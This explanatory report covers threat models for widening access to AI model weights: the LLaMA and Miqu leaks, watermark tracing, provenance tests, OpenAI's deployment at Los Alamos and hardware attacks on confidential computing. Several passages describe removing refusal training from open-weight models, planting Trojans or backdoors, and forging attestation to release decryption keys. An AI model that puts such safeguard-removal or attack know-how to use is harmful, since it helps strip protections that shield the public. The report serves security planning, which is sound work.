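# Threat Models for Widening Access to Deployed AI Model Weights

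## Model weights, kinds of access and threat models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs, and their final values hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, so developers who want to keep control of a model restrict who gets the file. Many only let outsiders send inputs to the model over the internet and read its replies. Some also let particular customers run the model on their own machines.

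Such restrictions can fail long after launch, for example when a recipient passes on a copy, a contractor shares a password, an employee leaves with files, or an intruder gets into a server. Access widening is any change after deployment that gives more people access to a model or gives someone a stronger kind of access. Security teams plan their defences from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what access and resources they have, and what they want. If a team bases its threat model on one kind of access and doesn't revise it when access widens, it ends up defending against an attacker who no longer matches the real one.

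### Who holds the file

Model weights attract thieves because training a large model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. These prices are old, but they illustrate the gap. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND judged that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

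The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) take up terabytes, so a transfer of them is easier to notice or block than the leak of a design idea, which an engineer can memorize. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read all of its weights, so a developer can require them to use software that answers their requests without giving them the file.

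How much of this help remains depends on where the model runs. With a hosted API (an application programming interface, through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's), the file stays on servers that the developer controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight" for a model that outsiders can reach only in this way. In an on-premises deployment, the file sits on hardware at the customer's site, and its safety depends on the customer's administrators, backups and physical security. An edge device, such as a phone, car or camera, stores the model locally, so every owner has a copy. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, concludes that putting a model on clients' devices gives malicious clients access to its internals. Encryption and special hardware can make the file harder to read in either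 setting, but the developer still goes from guarding a few sites of its own to relying on one more site for every customer, or one more device for every sale.

### Kinds of access

With query access, a person chooses an input and sees only the output. Salem and colleagues write this as an oracle that takes an input x and returns θ(x), where θ is the model with its weights. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that query access is enough for several high-impact attacks on AI agents, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds inputs that cause errors, inputs that waste the system's energy, and queries that extract facts about the training data. However, the attacker has to work by trial and error, and there are far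 too many possible inputs to search that way.

Partial access reveals some of the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted the kinds of access that developers might give outside testers into tiers. The middle tier includes the scores the model assigns to each possible next token, some of its internal activity, and further training on the tester's own data. An attacker with the same access learns more from each query and can sometimes work out details of the architecture from the scores. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* associates this tier with supply chains and with insiders of limited authority. It also finds that planting a persistent backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays in the model, often requires partial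 or white-box access.

White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and internal computations. Instead of guessing, an attacker with this access can compute how the output changes with the input and use that gradient to find an input that defeats the model. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods can uncover dangerous abilities that testing through inputs and outputs misses. White-box access to one model can also help an attacker against systems they can only query. NIST describes attacks that someone prepares with full access to one model and then uses against another, and a copy of the target itself should work even better.

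Testers can have white-box access to a model without possessing its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can let testers inspect the model's internals through an API or on the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer still has its logs and can end the session.

Write access is the ability to change the weights that a deployed system uses. NIST calls it model control and gives the example of an attacker inserting a Trojan, a change that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The harm falls on everyone who relies on the system. An intruder with write access to a hospital model's weights could corrupt its advice on certain cases without copying anything. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a developer that follows its advice still needs separate protection against tampering.

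An uncontrolled copy is a usable copy of the weights on machines that the developer cannot monitor or switch off. Its holder can read, retrain and run it without limit, but the copy does not by itself let them change the system that other people use. Because a saboteur may also have write access to that system's weights without having an uncontrolled copy, the kinds of access cannot be strictly ranked.

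The literature does not use these terms consistently. Most authors use "black-box" for query access and "grey-box" for anything between query access and white-box access, but NIST's examples of grey-box attackers include one who knows the model and its parameters and lacks only the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to a company that runs someone else's model and has its logs and prompts, but not its weights. Two threat models that both assume a grey-box attacker can therefore differ on whether that attacker has the weights.

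### What possession takes away from the developer

The notation of Salem and colleagues also shows where a developer's controls sit. They write a usage limit as a counter inside the oracle. Each query raises the count by one, and the oracle returns the model's answer until the count exceeds N, then returns nothing. In the white-box case, they give the attacker θ directly, so there is no oracle between the attacker and the model to count queries.

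Most of the other safeguards on a hosted model, such as logs of suspicious requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and the suspension of abusive accounts, also belong to the service around the model, so a copy of the weights comes without them. RAND concluded that once attackers have the weights, using the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can add a filter to the hosted model, replace it or shut it down, but it cannot withdraw copies running elsewhere. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that people who make child sexual abuse images favour open-source models because these run offline on a personal device, where moderation is unlikely.

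Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets the safeguard too. But a person who can alter the weights can remove it, and people often do this to open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article for the news site Transformer, reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The platform took down one that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

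Counts from other sources are of the same order but do not form a single trend. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 listings under one label in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper's figure for November 2025 was already about 7,000, but it covered more than one label. The tenfold rise under a single label is the strongest evidence of growth. None of these figures measures use, and there are fewer distinct models than listings because several uploaders offer versions of the same model.

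Tests provide better evidence of what the changes do. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which drew on 8,608 model repositories, tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of such requests on average, and the modified ones complied substantially more often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, the model complied with every harmful request in the set once the researchers had removed its restrictions. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Casper credits careful selection of training data with a roughly tenfold gain in resistance, but says that current methods withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at best.

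People who build the removal tools object that an unrestricted model is not necessarily meant for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one such tool, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That is a fair point about motives, but a developer who had counted on refusals as a defence still cannot rely on them, because it cannot control which holders of the weights remove them or why.

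All of this evidence concerns models that their developers published. It should also apply to a stolen closed model, since the thief would have the weights, just as a downloader does. The main difference is that a stolen frontier model, as a file of several terabytes, would need a rack of servers to run. This limits how many people could run it, though not what they could do with it.

Someone who holds an uncontrolled copy of a model can widen access to it unintentionally if others take over the computer it runs on. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, describes 293 days of research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys into thousands of open-source models running on computers outside the major AI platforms. The researchers found that criminals could easily take over these computers and use the models for spam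 or disinformation.

### RAND's framework of attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study remains a common reference for how well a developer should protect its weights, and its vocabulary recurs in later work. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and on-premises deployment at another organisation. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

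- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks, such as reconstructing a model from its outputs
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates

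Attackers fall into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up on the protection of research know-how, reprint the definitions. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can probably withstand it. (The follow-up renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to tell them apart from its new levels for know-how.)

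| Attacker | Effort behind one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
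| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

The measures become much more demanding from SL1 to SL5. SL1 requires sensible use of commercial products. SL2 requires good industry practice everywhere, with all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. At SL3, authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the organisation runs a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds isolated storage and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. SL5 puts the stored weights on a network with no outside connection, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody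 could yet achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

For widening access, the most important distinction is between SL2 and SL3. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore meet every SL2 requirement without adequate protection against an engineer who copies the weight file. SL3 is the lowest level that takes insiders into account. Recipients, contractors, departing staff and customers' administrators all start with some legitimate access, so an assurance that stops at SL2 is of little use to a developer worried about them.

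RAND's experts also scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security. A successful operation gets the attacker closer to the weights but may fall well short of a complete theft. RAND warns that many attempts together have a better chance than one, and the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The scores also reflect feasibility in 2024, when experts judging an amateur's abilities could not have accounted for the help that newer AI models provide. In its September 2026 test, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts.

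RAND also warns that different categories of attack are often independent routes to the weights, so strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. It adds that an otherwise secure system fails if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Every on-premises deployment creates such a copy unless the customer's security matches the developer's. But RAND wrote its security measures for AI companies, and a developer cannot simply impose them on a customer's building and staff.

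### When the assumed access is out of date

Suppose a company launches a model in January and offers it only through an API. Its security team assumes attackers can only query the model, so it spends its budget on filters, rate limits and account checks. In June the company lets a hospital run the model on the hospital's own servers. By the following January, a contractor at the hospital has backed up the weights and somebody has stolen the backup. The API filters still work, but they don't stop the thief, who can run the model without using the API.

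The team's threat model was correct when they wrote it but wrong a year later, even though nobody had changed the model and each decision may have looked reasonable to the person who made it. Salem and colleagues analyze an attacker who steals a model through queries and then uses it to probe the training data. They represent the theft by changing the attacker's access from black-box to white-box partway through the analysis. The same change can represent the theft of a backup.

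Access to model weights is easier to widen than to narrow again. A developer can cut off access that depends on its own servers by cancelling a password, closing an account or ending a contract, but it has no equivalent way to revoke a file on someone else's disk. The holder can easily duplicate the file, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that modified versions of a model are as easy to distribute as the original. In 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had permanently leaked from its developer, and its references include the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. Money spent on protecting the weights therefore has to prevent the first leak.

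## Copies given to researchers and early customers: LLaMA and Mistral

A developer that sends a model's weights to an approved outsider relies on the recipient's promises and security to keep them from spreading. Two well-documented leaks began this way, and neither required a break-in. In 2023 someone published LLaMA, a language model that Meta had sent to selected researchers. In 2024 a customer's employee published a model that the French company Mistral had supplied for early testing.

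### LLaMA: seven days from announcement to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), under a licence for noncommercial research. People applied through a link in the research paper, and Meta decided case by case, considering academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. It sent each successful applicant a link to download the files. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

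On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a torrent of the files appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted that someone posted a request on Meta's code page to add the torrent link there.

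Meta did manage to revoke one download link, which the leaker had accidentally left among the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who writes online as shawwn, found the working link and told his followers, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put up a full copy of his own, and he assumes thousands of people then downloaded it.

Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. On 6 March Meta said it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

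Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown requests. Its notice to the code-sharing site GitHub on 20 March 2023 named only Presser's repository, but other users had made so many copies of it that GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. The repository held a script for downloading the weights from somewhere else, so its removal, 17 days after the torrent appeared, took away a convenient route to the files but did not remove the files themselves.

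In June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered providing access through an API or a restricted environment run by Meta instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

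### Miqu: a customer's employee

Mistral had a much smaller group of recipients. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and the same day an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that some users suspected Mistral had covertly leaked the model itself, since it was known for releasing models with little fanfare, and others suspected an employee or a customer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

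Mensch said that the employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Quantising a model rounds its weights so that each takes up fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and lets it run on cheaper hardware. Mistral had built the model quickly for a few selected customers by retraining Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. Mensch did not say exactly what those customers had received. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one commenter wrote that Mistral had given some partners a quantised copy and that this was the file online. The commenter gave no source, but the account fits Mensch's statement. If it is right, Mistral compressed the model before sending it to the customer, and the employee passed on the file as received.

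Compression may have been meant to limit what a customer could do with the file, but it was a weak obstacle to reuse. A Hugging Face user called 152334H converted the weights from a 5-bit format to the 16-bit format that ordinary training software accepts, and commenters pointed out that people could now train the model further. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in rounding, but that loss does not seem to have mattered much. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that early community tests put miqu level with or ahead of Mistral's best open model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. Compression also made the file easier to share, since 70 billion weights fill about 44 gigabytes at 5 bits each, compared with about 140 at 16 bits.

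The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak. Mensch knew within days that the source was a customer's employee, and a mark unique to that customer would explain how. But he never said that he had learned this from the watermark, and Mistral had so few customers that it could have found out by asking around. The mark did not stop the employee from uploading the files or anyone else from running the model. Mistral did not try to have the files removed. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article.

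### Why a limited release tends to spread

Anyone who receives a model's weights can pass them on without the developer's agreement, and so can each new recipient. A licence binds only the people who accepted it. Meta could perhaps have sued the researcher who leaked LLaMA for breaking the licence, but a stranger who downloaded the torrent had never agreed to it. Copyright notices can get weights removed from websites that respond to them, but not from torrents or private disks.

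The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each one independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file in a given year. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for 10 recipients and about 98 per cent for 4,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real recipients differ widely in how careful they are. Still, a developer can vet people well and face a near-certain leak if it gives the file to enough of them. The value of n should be the number of people who can copy the file, which is larger than the number of agreements. In Mistral's case, the leak came from an employee of a company with which Mistral had a relationship.

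A larger group also makes the leaker harder to find. If 4,000 people hold identical files, the leaked copy could have come from any of them. In LLaMA's case, the best clue was a download link included in the torrent alongside the weights. Presser inferred that Meta had probably generated a separate link for each researcher and could look up whose it was. Meta did not publicly name a leaker at the time. Even if he was right, this method would not have identified a leaker careful enough to leave the link out.

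### Marked copies

A developer can trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights. It alters the weights in a secret pattern unique to each copy and records who received which one. If a copy appears in public, the developer can read the pattern and look up the recipient. The developer can also train each copy to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, which helps it recognise a copy that someone is running behind an API, where the developer can't inspect the weights.

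A mark needs only 12 bits to tell 4,000 recipients apart, since 12 yes-or-no digits have 4,096 combinations. Practical marks are much longer because recipients may try to damage them. Two recipients who average their copies, weight by weight, get a working model in which neither mark is intact. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of tracing in federated learning (where many participants train one model together), found that just embedding a mark in each copy did not withstand this. Preparing the marks against simulated mixtures during training worked better, and this method mostly held up when colluders combined whole layers instead of averaging weights. The researchers expect determined participants to make further efforts to remove the marks, and they warn that a participant could leak an earlier version of the model with weaker marks.

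*ZK-Trace* (2026) tested tracing under good conditions, in 16 runs that covered an image-recognition task and the detection of satellite-navigation interference. In each run, the researchers made ten marked copies of a model, then tried to trace every copy and every average of two copies. They traced all 160 single copies and 712 of the 720 averages, and they accused no innocent recipient. However, the marks lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on the satellite task and 6.1 on the image task, a loss that few paying customers would accept. The models were also small, so the results do not settle how well the same marks would survive in a large language model that someone had compressed, converted and retrained, as people did with miqu.

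Even a perfect trace shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it. If a thief steals the weights from a university's server, the mark identifies the university. The developer can then stop sending the university new models, demand an investigation or go to court, but none of these steps retrieves the file. Tracing is therefore mostly useful for deterring leaks, since recipients who know about the marks may take more care, and for protecting later releases.

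### How to check an alleged leak

Anyone can upload a large file and claim it is a company's secret model, so people need a way to tell real leaks from false ones. Reuters could not verify the LLaMA claims when Nellis reported them, and Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the files were authentic. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. This is the most convincing kind of check, but it requires a genuine copy. It also conflicts with tracing leaks by marking each recipient's files, because marked copies would not match exactly. If Di Ferrante's match was exact, Meta had not marked the files individually. Once every recipient has a different file, only the developer can easily confirm a leak, and it may choose not to.

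Outsiders who don't have the original can still test whether a suspicious model descends from one that is already public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the fact that each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order doesn't affect the output. Training begins from random numbers, so there is no reason for the fifth unit of one model to resemble the fifth unit of another that was trained separately. When someone retrains an existing model, however, the units usually stay where they were. The test therefore pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether the pairs line up in the original order. It produces a p-value, the probability of an alignment at least that close if the two models were unrelated.

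The researchers tried this on 21 models of one design, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. They then compared miqu with Llama 2 and got a p-value too small for the computer to represent, while two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

That confirms the part of Mensch's account about Llama 2, but it does not show that the model came from Mistral, since anyone could download Llama 2 and retrain it. The public had only Mensch's word for that, though he had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak. The test also fails if someone shuffles the units before uploading the file. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that compares two sets of weights that a forger would have to shuffle in the same way. This version still worked after shuffling and after whole layers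 were retrained, but unlike the first, it does not give an exact probability.

Both versions treat a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs as independent. This helps a developer distinguish a stolen file from an imitation, which can behave alike but call for different responses.

When a suspected copy is available only through an API, investigators have to work from its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the tendency of a derived model to behave more like its parent than like unrelated models. It tests this method on more than 600 models, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters, compared with miqu's 70 billion. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a developer fed data to its model during training, which leaves a faint trace in what the model memorizes. Its tests give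 exact probabilities, but they require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining a set of models. For anyone else to verify the result, the developer must also disclose part of its training record, which many developers would rather not do.

### Whether researchers need the weights

Meta argued for sharing LLaMA because few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. The senators who criticised the release accepted much of this. They wrote that a full model allows testing that closed systems make difficult, and that many experts think open access helps people find and fix flaws. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open systems also prevent a monopoly by a few companies.

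But the senators pointed to how LLaMA could help a fraudster. It wrote a note from a supposed son begging for money, a request ChatGPT refused. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that nobody knew the full abilities of such models, so wider distribution raised the odds that someone would discover a dangerous ability. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, worried that leaks would make companies less willing to trust academics in future.

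There was little evidence at the time of the widespread abuse that people had feared. The Verge quoted two researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no documented cases of malicious use of language models. Biderman expected a shortage of hardware to be the main limit on LLaMA's use. But these judgements concerned a model from early 2023 that took skill to operate, so they offer little reassurance about the much more capable models that developers might share today.

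Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made perhaps the sharpest criticism, which applies whichever side is right about openness. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Researchers who followed the rules still had to apply and wait, while people who ignored them had the files within a week. A developer that expects a limited release to leak would do better to decide whether it could accept full publication, and to withhold the weights if it could not.

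Meta has since moved towards publishing its model weights. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research when LLaMA leaked and has since left, still argued for openness in Amii's *Why Every AI Lab Must Open Its Doors with Joelle Pineau* (2025). According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), the company released an open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

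Developers of closed-weight models can give evaluators any of the tiers of access that Charnock and colleagues set out, without sending them the weights file. This access can also have an end date. When Anthropic brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models in 2026, the initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed.

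A researcher with a private copy can run any experiment for as long as they like, and the developer cannot watch or interrupt. An evaluator who works on the developer's servers is less independent, because they rely on the developer's continued goodwill. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but their agreement still required Anthropic's consent for any extension.

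## Models run on a customer's premises: Los Alamos and confidential computing

Some customers can't use a model on the developer's servers because their data isn't allowed to leave their network. The developer then has to install the model on the customer's network, as OpenAI did in 2025 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

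OpenAI and the US government announced the deal on 30 January 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1, or another of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos said in its own announcement that it would move Venado to a classified network.

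An OpenAI representative brought o3's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting in January 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado but did not describe the delivery, so the details about the briefcases come from Vox's account.

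The date Venado changed networks is less clear. Vox says it moved in August, after scientists had used the model for many kinds of research. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), dated 15 May, describes the move as already under way, and in late August the laboratory said only that it had happened "earlier this year". A threat model would need the exact date. If Vox is right, the weights spent up to three months on a machine that served unclassified projects, where more people could have reached them. If the laboratory finished the move in May, the weights may have gone onto the classified network almost immediately.

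Scientists type their questions at desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT, so they have only query access. But the people who administer Venado could in principle copy the file. The change of network cut off a number of scientific projects, according to Vox, while it let weapons researchers use the model on classified work.

OpenAI has since widened access at the national laboratories without needing more copies of the weights. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), OpenAI promised its coding tool Codex to about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities, and offered selected cybersecurity researchers its advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI runs such services on its own servers, but another classified machine would need its own copy of the weights. NNSA (2026), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, plans two more supercomputers at Los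 Alamos, Mission and Vision, and expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Its announcement doesn't mention OpenAI, but if the company's models go onto these machines too, the laboratory will have more copies of the weights to guard.

### What changes when the customer holds the hardware

The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. This blocks most remote thieves, but it also prevents OpenAI from reading the logs or shutting down the model from its own offices. Unless OpenAI has staff on site who can do this, the weights on Venado are an uncontrolled copy, even though a nuclear weapons laboratory guards its buildings better than most customers do.

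A developer that sends weights to a customer also has to trust people it has never met. The customer hires and vets its own administrators. Technicians from the hardware makers may visit to repair the machine, and a failed drive returned to the manufacturer may still hold part of the weights. Someone could also tamper with a spare part before it arrives.

Copies also build up over time. Automatic backups may include the weights without anyone deciding that they should. Los Alamos keeps some of its nuclear data on magnetic tapes, and if a customer stored a model on tapes like these, that copy could outlast the one on the computer by years. On a closed network, somebody has to carry in each new version of the model, and the old version stays until somebody deletes it.

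When the hardware is eventually retired, someone will have to wipe or destroy every drive that has held the weights. Supercomputers last around three to five years on average, according to Vox, so Venado, which opened in April 2024, could be retired between 2027 and 2029. A developer can prepare for this in the contract, for example by requiring a list of all copies, the destruction of failed drives on site, and its own consent before the customer adds a location. OpenAI had an advantage because the laboratory announced the change of network and the three groups of users months before the weights arrived. Another customer may open a second data centre or merge with a competitor without having planned to when it signed.

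Google offers a commercial version of the arrangement, Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, in which customers run Gemini models on servers in their own data centres. A company selling to many businesses can't send an armed escort to each one or assume that they all have guards like those at a weapons laboratory. It needs protection that still works once the customer has the file.

### How confidential computing works

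Confidential computing, which RAND requires from SL4 upwards, is the main technical answer. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to approved software running on genuine hardware. A typical system works as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever this area writes to memory. An administrator who looks at the memory sees scrambled data.
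2. Each processor holds a secret signing key that ordinary software cannot read. A certificate from the manufacturer lets outsiders check that a signature came from a genuine processor.
3. When the software that runs the model starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it. This is attestation.
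4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

Confidential computing is usually meant to protect a customer's data from a cloud company. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes users who upload data to remote servers they do not control and want assurance that it stays private. In an on-premises deployment, the developer needs protection from the customer, because its model weights are on the customer's machine.

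This arrangement restores some of the control that a developer loses by handing over a file. If the customer breaks the contract, the developer can withhold the key the next time the machine restarts, which leaves the encrypted file on the disk useless. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so approved software with a flaw could still leak the weights. A machine on a closed network, like Venado, also cannot contact a key server at the developer's offices, so either the server has to be on the customer's site or someone has to carry the key in. In both cases the developer may lose its ability to withhold the key. Neither Vox nor the laboratory's August 2025 announcement mentions whether Venado uses confidential computing.

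Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs (graphics processing units), so the protection has to cover these chips too. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that recent Nvidia GPUs encrypt their traffic with the main processor and with other GPUs in the same protected group. But the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every use would be too slow. Access controls keep other software out, but they may not stop someone who probes the hardware directly.

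The largest group of chips that confidential computing can protect is one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which NNSA has chosen for Mission and Vision. Traffic between racks is not protected, and one unprotected machine is enough to break the chain of protection. Jain and colleagues estimate the slowdown from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 per cent and report that most models in service run without it.

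### TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap

In autumn 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks on confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and can observe or alter the data passing between them. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the first two devices at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of the device | Memory affected | What failed |
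|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | About $50 | DDR4 | Confidentiality of memory and attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Confidentiality of memory and attestation |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Confidentiality of memory and attestation |

WireTap worked even though the memory was encrypted. The Intel processors it targeted used deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data into the same scrambled form (The Hacker News, 2025). An observer can therefore build a dictionary of these forms and use it to work out the original data. The researchers used this to recover the processor's signing key in 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

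TEE.fail extended the approach to newer servers. The two earlier attacks were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, whereas Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6 line among those affected. Schneier (2025) noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the newer attack also requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. That is an obstacle for an outsider, but the administrators of an on-premises server usually have this control already.

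Someone with a stolen signing key can undermine the fourth step above by signing a false report that approved software is running in a protected area. The developer's server will then release the decryption key. The problem extends to GPUs because, as SecurityWeek reported, Nvidia's protection relies on the main processor's protected area. TEE.fail showed that GPU workloads running outside the protected area could still pass Nvidia's attestation.

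The false report can come from a machine other than the customer's. If the developer's server accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could extract a key from a server they had bought themselves and use it to forge the report. As a partial remedy, Intel notes that owners can use certificates to show during attestation which machines they control. A developer can then release keys only to listed machines, so a key extracted from any other server won't work. But this doesn't protect the developer from a dishonest employee of the customer who works in the same building as the listed machines.

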